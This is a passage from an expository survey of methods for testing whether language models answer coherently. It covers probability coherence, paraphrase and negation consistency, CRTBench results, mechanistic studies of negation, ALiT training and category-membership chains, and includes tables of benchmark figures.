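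Calibration can't solve this problem. Both words continue the same text, so ModelLog multiplies their odds by the same number, and whichever was more likely before calibration is still more likely afterwards. The monotonicity test therefore only checks whether "insect" is a more likely next word than "flea". The probabilities of the two words also can't add up to more than 1. If "flea" has a raw probability of 0.9, "insect" can have at most 0.1, even if the model would almost always answer "yes" when asked whether a flea is an insect. Likewise, "is a mammal" can be a less likely continuation than "is a dog" even when the model is just as confident that it is true. Both are further examples of the generator–validator gap.

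The averages fit this explanation. From the smallest to the largest Gemma-3 model, the mean probability of the specific word rose from 0.53 to 0.70, while that of the broader word fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Small models also benefit from assigning high probability to few conditions, since an implication scores well when its condition is improbable. When Richardson and colleagues also required both true statements to be probable, Gemma-3 went from 39.5% to 40.7% and Qwen3 from 51.6% to 53.3%. The decline disappeared in these two families, but Llama still fell from 60.8% to 43.9%. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. A yes/no question about each word is a better test of coherence between "flea" and "insect", because a "yes" to one takes no probability away from a "yes" to the other.

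Transitivity is further complicated by having two premises. For Gemma-3 12B, the mean probabilities were 0.64 and 0.72 for the premises and 0.40 for the conclusion. To be coherent, the conclusion's mean must be at least 0.64 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.36, so these averages are no evidence of incoherence, though individual examples may still violate the rule.

The low negation scores are also weak evidence about what the model would affirm, although they look more damaging. The test requires exactly one of two continuations to be valid, and a pair scores above the baseline only if one probability is above 0.5 and the other is below. Gemma-3 12B failed this for about four pairs in five. But a valid next word doesn't have to make a true sentence. For example, "dog" is a natural word after "A golden retriever is not a", because the sentence might end "dog for a small flat".

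### Stated, returned and probed probabilities

A tester can also ask a model to state a probability. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, did this with 517 claims whose truth is uncertain, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. Each claim had a negation, a more specific version and a more general version. They tested seven models, using 100 of the claims for GPT-4o and 400 for the others. In the basic version of the test, they averaged five answers to each question.

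On average, the models gave the original claim a higher probability than the more specific one in 58% of pairs, and a lower probability than the more general one in 72%. The probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to a total more than 5 percentage points away from 100% in 86% of pairs, and more than 15 points away in 64%. The first two percentages, which measure monotonicity, look worse than they should because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures. They argue that the added detail always changes the probability somewhat, but the change may be smaller than the gaps between the round numbers that models tend to state.

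Some newer models return probabilities directly. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label on each item, they asked whether it was the right one and, separately, whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs. They compared Jev with Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary language model whose probabilities they read in two ways.

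| Source of the probabilities | Mean gap from a sum of 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen3.8 27B's token probabilities usually add up to less than 1, while its stated probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 on average. A tester who used only one of these measures would have seen an error in only one direction and described it as a property of the model.

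Jev was more coherent than Qwen even when the two were similarly confident. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 leave little room for a gap, so Li, He and Li also compared pairs where both systems gave the positive statement similar probabilities. The gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's token probabilities. Jev still had inconsistencies that noise did not fully explain. Asking it the same question twice produced slightly different numbers, but that noise would give a coherent system a gap of only 0.013. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. It also broke monotonicity by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, for example by giving "the label is neutral" a higher probability than "the label is not contradiction". Newer general models may do better, since Li, He and Li cite a 2026 comparison in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

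A system can pass all of these checks without reading the questions. If it gives each label a probability of 1/3 and each negation 2/3, its answers are coherent but uninformative. Li, He and Li therefore also checked accuracy. The label given the highest probability was correct for 63.8% of items with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen3.8 27B.

A third approach reads probabilities from a model's internal activity. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied how well a model's belief holds up when combined with other statements the model doesn't reject. They trained probes, small classifiers that take this activity as input, to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, false or neither, and trained others for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". Across 12 models and three subjects, at most 0.21% of the pairs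 they measured were exactly coherent. But the median distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities was only 0.015 per probability for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the definitions of words.

### Why exact criteria nearly always fail

Dies and colleagues allowed a tolerance of only 0.00000001, a test almost any measurement would fail, so a figure like 0.21% does not show that the models' probabilities are hopelessly incoherent. Suppose a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1 apart from normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sum would come within 0.00000001 of 1 about once in 2.5 million pairs, but within 0.05 of 1 in nearly 99% of pairs.

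Their criteria consist of inequalities, which sound easier to satisfy, but these leave almost as little room. In the logic they use, "Given x, P" has the same status as P unless x is false, in which case it counts as neither true nor false. This sets an upper limit on each probability of the conditional:

- P(conditional true) ≤ P(P true)
- P(conditional false) ≤ P(P false)
- P(conditional neither) ≤ P(P neither) + P(x false)

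The three limits add up to 1 + P(x false), and the three probabilities on the left must add up to 1, so the total room for error is P(x false). The study used only statements x that the model didn't reject, so P(x false) is often small. If it is 0.01, the conditional's three probabilities must match those of P almost perfectly, even though the two sets come from different probes.

Monotonicity has the same weakness when two statements are about equally probable. If a model's underlying probabilities for "Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is an unmarried man" are the same, random errors will put them in the wrong order about half the time.

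Rounding can have the opposite effect. The values 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of the probabilities that Qwen3.8 27B stated, and they add up to exactly 1. The sum of its stated probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, against 19.0% for Jev, but its mean gap was almost twice as large. A model that states only a few round numbers can often pass an exact test and still make large errors when it fails.

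It is therefore better to report the size of the violations. For negation, this is the mean of |p + p′ − 1|, and for an entailment from A to B, it is the mean of max(0, P(A) − P(B)). The tester can also report the share of violations above a tolerance chosen in advance, such as 0.05, and the gap that repeating the same question would produce. Results that use different measures of distance need converting before they can be compared. For example, Jev's gap of 0.064 for a statement and its negation corresponds to 0.032 on the scale that Dies and colleagues use, because the nearest coherent pair changes each probability by 0.032.

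Shuffling the pairs provides a baseline, much as the share of affirmed conclusions does for τ. The tester pairs each statement's probability with the probability of a different, randomly chosen statement's negation and recalculates the gap. If half the statements in the set are true, a perfect model has a mean gap of 0 on the real pairs and about 0.5 on the shuffled ones. The system that always answers 1/3 and 2/3 has a mean gap of 0 on both.

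## Testing paraphrase and negation

A paraphrase should leave a model's answer unchanged, and a negation should change it. Both tests are therefore easy to score, and a tester can start from almost any question. Writing the items is harder. If a paraphrase shifts the meaning slightly, or a negated question is ambiguous, a conflict between the answers may be the tester's fault.

### Building paraphrases

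Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, the set behind the "Homeland" example, largely by hand. They began with one sentence pattern for each of 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace. They added the correct patterns from an automatically generated collection, took others from Wikipedia sentences, and wrote more themselves. Two other experts then revised the patterns and dropped any they couldn't agree on, leaving 328. Graduate students judged a sample and agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of paraphrases and 98.3% of pairs that were not paraphrases.

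The agreement score covers only relations with one right answer per subject. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania for one wording and Bulgaria for the other hasn't contradicted itself.

Writing paraphrases by hand is slow, so larger sets rely on language models. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks, two on facts and two on mathematics. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and a separate inference model checked that each entailed the other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs and judged them equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

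Even a few bad paraphrases can affect a score that counts any disagreement within a set. With five paraphrases per question and independent errors, a 2% error rate would put at least one faulty paraphrase in about 10% of the sets, and an 8% rate would do so in about 34%. Not every faulty paraphrase changes the model's answer. Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions after a stricter check with several judges, but a tester with a less careful procedure should read the sets where the model's answers disagree before blaming the model.

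The tested model can also write the paraphrases itself. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 to reword questions and to translate them from English into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. If the model then answers its own version differently from the original, the inconsistency can't be explained by the model and the tester understanding the words differently. The method only works if the model is good at paraphrasing. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the question instead of rewording it, so Ohmer and colleagues dropped those results.

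### How much the wording matters

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT-era models gave matching answers to different wordings of the same fact. The models did so for only 49.8% to 61.1% of pairs of wordings. The larger standard BERT got 65.7% of the facts right in at least one wording, but only 29.5% right in every wording. Its answers matched more often for facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than for facts it never got right (48.1%).

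GPT-3.5 was still inconsistent on obscure facts. When Ohmer and colleagues asked it who had won medals in Olympic downhill skiing, its answers to a question and to the model's own paraphrase of it matched 61.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when they asked the identical question twice. For the women's bronze medallist of 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli in response to the original wording and Karin Dedler in response to the paraphrase. Its answers were also inconsistent across translations. On a natural language inference benchmark, it gave the same verdict in English and German only 51.2% of the time.

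Accuracy can hide this instability. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, always taking the most likely output so that random sampling could not explain the differences. These are four of their results:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority answer | Original differs from majority | Any disagreement in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 14% | 30% |
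| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3% | 15% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 22% | 47% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy moved by only 0.1 points because the questions it lost and the questions it gained almost cancelled out.

The last column doesn't measure how often answers contradict each other, though. For the two factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted a disagreement whenever the labels differed. Qwen3 1.7B answered correctly about 1% of the time, so most of its disagreements must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. The labels also miss some conflicts, since two different wrong names both count as "incorrect". To measure contradiction, a tester has to compare the answers themselves.

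Larger Qwen3 models were more stable, and so were models that reasoned before answering, but neither size nor reasoning made them fully stable. As a simple remedy, Faghih and colleagues also had models write several paraphrases before answering. Six of the seven models tested then gave more correct answers, but often because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

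### Adding context instead of rewording

*Is This Your Final Answer?* introduces cross-contextual consistency, or C3, which avoids the problem of faulty paraphrases by leaving the question alone. The tester puts a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. For a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, the added sentence observes that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The sentence must not hint at the answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, then calculated

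C3 = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers,

with the distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The numbers below show how well this score predicts whether an answer is correct. Each is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, averaged over 16 models, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Benchmark | Repeating the question | Paraphrasing it | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
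| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| SimpleQA | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

C3 did best on all four, though on statistics it was barely better than guessing. Surprisingly, paraphrasing did worse than repeating the question, both here and on the study's other two benchmarks. The researchers blame paraphrases that change the meaning, for example by swapping who did what while keeping the same words.

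C3 can't detect a stable wrong answer, and it doesn't test whether a model accepts what its answer implies. But it is a useful baseline for tests that do. If an irrelevant sentence changes a model's answer to a question 10% of the time, a 10% conflict rate between that question and its paraphrase is weak evidence that the paraphrasing caused the conflicts.

The added text has to be neutral because irrelevant text can easily change a model's answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that BERT completed "Birds can" with "fly", but with "talk" when they put "Talk?" in front.

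### Building negations

Kassner and Schütze also negated 42,867 fill-in-the-blank sentences by hand, inserting words such as "not", and checked whether the model's first choice changed. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability in the negated version. It also completed "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". On the largest group of facts, which had one right answer per subject, BERT's first choice stayed the same for 45% of the sentences. An older model, ELMo, kept its first choice for up to 89%.

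In another experiment, they trained BERT from scratch on invented facts, with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It completed only about 20% of new sentences correctly. But when they trained it to classify sentences as true or false, it got every new sentence right. The comparison is unequal because of the extra training, but completing negated sentences and judging them already gave very different impressions of what a model could do.

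García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) showed in *This is not a Dataset* that judging has its own pitfalls, using 381,300 true/false sentences built from WordNet. They filled templates with related words, such as "bill" and "bird", and replaced one word with a random distractor to make false pairs. Two native speakers checked 220 of the sentences and agreed with about 90% of the labels, but thought most of the sentences were unlikely to come from a real speaker.

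Each pair of words produces four kinds of sentence. The figures are accuracies for two of the models, which received no training on the task:

| Example | Usual answer | Flan-T5 XXL | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds | true | 86.1% | 96.3% |
| Bills are never part of birds | false | 96.1% | 3.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies | false | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies | true | 6.2% | 99.3% |

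LLaMA labeled nearly every sentence true. Flan-T5 looks excellent in the first three rows, but it labeled almost every negated sentence false, whether or not it was. Without the fourth row, Flan-T5 would have appeared to understand negation very well. A balanced set therefore needs true negated sentences as well as false ones.

Negated items should also vary the form of negation. Accuracy fell sharply when Hasan and colleagues changed "incorrect" to "not correct" in a question, so a test of what a model has stored about bachelors should use both "unmarried" and "not married". Otherwise, difficulty with one form could be mistaken for a gap in the model's knowledge of the concept.

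### CRTBench

CRTBench is the benchmark from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, the source of the earlier family consistency figures. Its 350 families of five questions cover seven categories of logic problem, with 50 families in each. The main transformations are as follows:

- Contrapositive: turn "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". The answer stays the same.
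- Double negation: add two negations that cancel out. The answer stays the same.
- Negation flip: negate the question, which should usually reverse the answer.
- Passive voice: change the grammar but not the logic, as a control.

Some families instead use De Morgan's laws (for example, "not both" means that at least one is false) or swap quantifiers ("not all" for "some are not"). The researchers checked the questions by hand, but did not measure agreement between independent judges. In April 2026 they asked five models to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and tested two of them again with high reasoning effort. The last four columns show how often a model answered both the base question and the transformed version correctly, in percent:

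| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
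| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, are almost equally accurate on the base questions, but GPT-5.4-mini fails about 40% of families and o4-mini fails only 3%. Setting GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort to high closes most of that gap. Telling it to think step by step raises its family consistency by only 1.4 points.

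Reasoning effort seems to do nothing for GPT-5.4, whose family consistency is 86.6% either way. But the failures are in completely different places. Converting the percentages into families gives:

| Category (50 families each) | Failed, no reasoning | Failed, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 25 | 3 |
| Conditional fallacies | 8 | 1 |
| Propositional logic | 7 | 0 |
| Quantifiers | 4 | 40 |
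| Syllogisms | 3 | 3 |
| De Morgan's laws | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-step inference | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Without the quantifier families, reasoning would have raised GPT-5.4's consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%.

### What the CRTBench items test

CRTBench mostly tests inference. One base question gives the premises "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "It is raining", and asks whether the ground is wet, so the model doesn't need any stored facts about rain. But the sample item on nested negation asks whether cats are mammals without giving any premises. The nested negation category is closer to a consistency test for stored facts, and it accounts for more than half of GPT-5.4's failures without reasoning.

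The labels on the transformations aren't always accurate. The rain example has a real contrapositive, in which the first premise becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." But in the family about cats, the question labelled as a contrapositive is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" The original statement has no "if P then Q" form, so this is just another question about a negated statement. The question labelled as passive in the same family asks whether the statement that cats are mammals is accurate, which isn't a passive version of the original. GPT-5.4-mini's 72.4% on contrapositives therefore covers a mixed group of items and doesn't show that the model has trouble with contraposition in particular.

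Some items are also ambiguous because they use "not" inside a question. The expected answer to "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" is yes, but someone who reads the opening words as a request for confirmation would answer no, because the ground is wet. The capital letters make the intended reading clearer, but a model that answers no may still have interpreted the negations correctly.

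The quantifier failures are the hardest to interpret. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered 131 of the 250 quantifier questions correctly and answered "Cannot be determined" to the other 119, which all counted as wrong. It failed 40 of the 50 families, but it never gave a wrong yes or no, so it never asserted two contradictory things.

A dispute between traditional and modern logic might explain some of these answers. In traditional logic, "All the apples in the box are red" implies "Some apples in the box are red", but in modern logic it doesn't, because the first sentence counts as true even if the box has no apples in it. A careful reasoner could then say that the second can't be determined from the first. Models can follow unstated conventions like this quite consistently. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 120 logic problems that left open how to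 interpret negation, and the two models' answers matched on all of them.

The CRTBench paper prints no quantifier questions, so readers can't check how many depend on this dispute. The dispute can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions and to 38 of the 50 double negations. In at least 14 families, it gave a definite answer to the base question but not to an equivalent version. A simple test is to add a premise such as "There is at least one apple in the box" and see whether the abstentions disappear, which would mean the convention was responsible.

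### Open answers to negated questions

Models do much worse when they have to come up with an answer themselves. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* pairs questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with their negations, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a correct answer to the second question, but models often answer "Madrid" to both.

The researchers took questions from six benchmarks, two on facts, two on logical reasoning and two on images. They negated each question by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", changing as little else as possible. GPT-5.6 Luna then checked whether each negated question was grammatical, had one clear meaning and negated the whole original. This check removed 17% of the 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions, mostly because "never" had added a reference to time. Three of the researchers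 checked 240 pairs themselves, and all three agreed on whether the whole original was negated for only 77% of those pairs.

They scored only the questions that a model had first answered correctly. The table shows how often each model then gave the same answer to the negated question:

| Model | Average repetition | PopQA (questions about facts) | RippleEdits (sentences to complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
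| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 59.2% | 85.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 41.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 44.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 44.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 33.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 31.8% | 55.2% |

When the models did change their answer, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right type, such as another city. The models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, at least on average across the six open models. One might expect the opposite, since a model that is confident the answer is Madrid has a clear answer to avoid.

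The models also favoured certain answers to negated questions, and they repeated the original answer more often when it was a favoured one. This held in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. But part of this association results from the method, because the researchers identified the favoured answers from the same responses, so each wrong repetition of "Paris" also counted towards making "Paris" a favoured answer.

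### Suppression and substitution inside the model

The study also looked for the cause inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. It focused on individual neurons and on attention heads, which move information between tokens.

When Gemma successfully changed its answer, the word "not" first affected how the model processed words such as "the capital of". The effect then reached the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. There, the model's internal state changed in much the same way whatever the question. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The change therefore seems to be a general signal to answer differently, without specifying a new answer.

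Later parts of the model respond to this signal in three ways. Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which promotes cities in general. Some neurons then promote particular cities, such as "Paris". People, by contrast, are thought to handle negation by recalling the original answer and using it to decide what to exclude. The model's method can fail because it suppresses the original answer too weakly, or because the particular city it promotes is itself the original answer.

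The failures partly fit this account. In successful cases, one important attention head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%, but in failures it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the effect of negation on 256 neurons reduced repetition to 58.6% in cases where the model had always repeated its answer.

The link with confidence is less well supported. If models repeat confident answers because they retrieve them more strongly, the attention paths that carry the original answer should support it more in failures than in successes. The researchers tested for this difference directly and didn't find it in any of the four models. Subtracting the average change also had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B at the main layer they tested. There is good evidence that suppression and substitution describe what happens in Gemma, but it is still unclear why confident answers are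 harder to overturn.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for the failures. The researchers gave open models 648 negated prompts, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong completion. The right one had the higher probability only 45% to 58% of the time. Yet adding the negation shifted the odds in the right direction for at least 95% of prompts, so it did affect the models' predictions. The researchers traced the errors to attention heads in later layers that promote words like "bird" because they often appear with "fly". Switching off attention in those layers raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%. That range is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts.

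Both studies find that negation affects a model's internal processing, but often too weakly to change the answer. They differ on whether the correction itself is inadequate or a separate shortcut overrides it. Both explanations could be true, and neither study shows what happens inside the largest commercial models.

### Training models to change their answer

The suppression account suggests a remedy, which is to train the model to make a larger correction when it is more confident. The researchers call their method Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a token before converting the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change that negation already makes to these scores and exaggerates it:

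target = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

If β is 1, the target is the model's current output for the negated question. ALiT uses the smallest β of at least 1 that puts another token ahead of the original answer by as much as that answer led in the ordinary question. For example, if "Madrid" led the next-highest token by 4 in the ordinary question, another token must lead "Madrid" by 4 in the target. The method caps β at 20. A second part of the training penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

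The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA and compared ALiT with three standard methods. The table shows the results on the other five benchmarks. Its last column is 100% minus the share of the most common answer.

| Training | Changes its answer | New answer is the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning on another answer | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
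| Training to prefer another answer | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |
| Penalising the original answer | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |

ALiT is the only method that does well in every column. With fine-tuning, the model learned to fall back on a few stock answers, and with the last two methods it often gave the wrong kind of answer. ALiT lowered Gemma's average on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

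The reported rates of changed answers also seem inconsistent. The paper reports that ALiT raised the rate to 40.2% when the original answer was the model's favourite and 67.1% when it wasn't. Both figures are below the overall rate of 85.0%, so it can't be their average unless the paper weights the cases very differently in the two calculations. The overall improvement is large enough to be convincing, but it is hard to tell how much ALiT helps with favourite answers.

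### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The CRTBench results suggest that negation is close to solved. GPT-5.4 answered both the base question and its negation flip correctly in 98.6% of families, and o4-mini did so in 99.1%. In the open-answer study, however, GPT-5.6 Luna failed more than half the time. The studies tested different models, but their tasks differ so much that the models are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

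A yes/no question gives the model a claim to judge, while an open question requires it to produce an answer. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", everything except the word "not" points to Madrid, and no other city stands out as the best reply. This is another example of the generator–validator gap. A model that answers "Madrid" may still reject the statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". If it does, its mistake is weak evidence about what it has stored about Spain.

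Hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a helpful reader might assume that the "not" is a slip and answer the question the user probably meant. This would also explain why models repeat confident answers more often, since the "not" looks more like a mistake when the intended question is more obvious. The benchmark doesn't rule this out, because checkers were told not to reject questions for being unusual, and the study gives no figures for how people answer them.

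But misreading an odd question probably doesn't fully explain the repetition. All eight models repeated their original answers more often on the sentences from RippleEdits, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", than on the PopQA questions. These sentences are easier to read literally, and completing one with the original answer makes it plainly false. Reasoning could also affect the results, and the paper doesn't state whether the two commercial models reasoned before answering.

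A tester can separate these explanations by asking about the same fact in several ways:

| Question | Correct answer | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Is Madrid the capital of Spain? | yes | the model lacks the fact |
| Is it false that Madrid is the capital of Spain? | no | trouble judging a negated claim |
| Name a city that is not the capital of Spain. | any other city | trouble producing an alternative |
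| What is not the capital of Spain? | any other city | if only this one fails, the odd wording |

The third question is a natural request, so comparing it with the fourth shows how much of the repetition comes from the wording. The set should also include false claims, such as "Seville is the capital of Spain." Neither study covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it would be worth running this test on them before assuming that current models share the weaknesses found in either study.

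## Testing category membership, word entailment and definitions

A paraphrase or a negation keeps to the same claim, but in the bachelor case the second question uses a different word, so the model has to connect what it has stored about "bachelor" with what it has stored about "unmarried". Testers check similar connections by asking which categories something belongs to, which verbs imply other verbs, or whether an example fits a concept the model has already defined.

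### Single category steps

The simplest test checks whether a model that accepts "A poodle is a dog" also accepts "A poodle is an animal". The tester supplies the premise that every dog is an animal, unless the test also asks the model whether that premise is true.

In an early related test, *Are Red Roses Red?* (2019), Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh turned a model's answers into new questions. A model that answers "red" to "What color is the rose?" should answer yes to "Is the rose red?" Each question came with a picture or a passage, so the test didn't cover stored facts. Tests of stored categories began with BERT. *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) reports that Ettinger (2020) had BERT complete sentences and found that it reliably produced the right category for a noun. Also in 2020, Ravichander and colleagues concluded that this success did not reflect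 systematic knowledge.

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict yes/no test built from 276 pairs of WordNet categories. A model passed the pair "cat" and "animal" only if it answered yes to "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" and no to the same question with each of four wrong categories, such as "vehicle" or "fruit". A model that always gives the same answer fails every pair, and random guessing passes about 3% of them. Most of the 14 models did well, although they had only about 7 to 11 billion parameters.

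The same study tested whether models use these categories. Given a text about a dog beside a tree, for instance, a model should answer that there is an animal beside the tree. The study compared seven text-only models with versions of them that had further training on images. Six of the seven image-trained versions did better than their text-only counterparts, even though the questions contained no images. Most pairs did about equally well on the direct questions about cats and animals, so models that are equally good at identifying categories can still differ in how well they use them.

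If the wrong categories are as distant as "vehicle", the direct questions are easy, because a model can answer them just by detecting that "cat" and "animal" are related. The hypernym set that Rodriguez and colleagues used for RankAlign also includes false pairs that are more alike. Another precaution is to swap the words, since a model that detects only relatedness will answer yes in both orders. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) did this with parts and wholes, following a correct answer to "Is the wheel a part of the car?" with "Is the car a part of the wheel?"

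*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.1 to test whether the models encode the direction of the relation between two words. Reversing the words lowered accuracy on hypernyms by only 0.07 to 0.09, but the models represented a word's relation to a broader category better than its relation to a narrower one.

### Chains of categories

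Longer chains allow more checks. The chain dog, canine, mammal, vertebrate, animal has four direct links, such as "A dog is a canine", and six longer ones, such as "A dog is a mammal". Any three categories, taken in order, give a transitivity constraint, so there are ten. Two invented models, each with one wrong answer out of ten, get very different scores:

| The only statement rejected | Constraints that apply | Broken | τ |
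|---|---|---|---|
| A dog is a vertebrate | 9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| A canine is a mammal | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The first model accepts that dogs are mammals and that mammals are vertebrates but denies that dogs are vertebrates, so its answers conflict. The second model's mistake only removes three constraints from the calculation. A chain test can't detect an error in a direct link, so testers should report accuracy on those links alongside τ.

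Lin and Ng ran a test of this kind on BERT in 2022. According to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), they collected about 4,000 word pairs and used a simple classifier to judge from BERT's internal representations whether one word named a broader category than the other. When the classifier correctly judged that B was broader than A and C was broader than B, it also correctly judged that C was broader than A about 80% of the time. These judgments came from the classifier, so BERT itself might have answered differently.

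Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested longer chains with multiple-choice questions. They named a species, such as the anemone fish, and asked for its class at each level of a taxonomy, with four options from the same level. Models got credit for a chain only if every answer was right. These are the percentages for GPT-4o and for the language components of three smaller image models:

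| Model | Animal species | Plant species | Bird species | Common animals | Man-made objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.9 | 96.7 | 98.8 | 89.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.1 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 68.1 | 35.1 |
| InternVL3 8B | 54.2 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 69.9 | 31.9 |
| LLaVA-OV 7B | 11.6 | 28.5 | 33.5 | 56.9 | 29.3 |

As with family consistency, long chains exaggerate the differences between models. The taxonomy of animal species has six levels, and the question states the lowest, so the model has five left to answer. If errors are independent, Qwen's 52.1% corresponds to about 88% accuracy per question and GPT-4o's 96.9% to about 99%.

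These chains mostly test knowledge of biology. Someone can know what "blue jay" means without knowing that blue jays belong to the order Passeriformes. The low scores for man-made objects come partly from WordNet's categories, some of which are odd. Qin and colleagues dropped 315 of their 1,216 nouns, many because the categories above them were too abstract or, as with "bubble" under "ball", doubtful. GPT-4o may often have rejected a category that a person would also reject.

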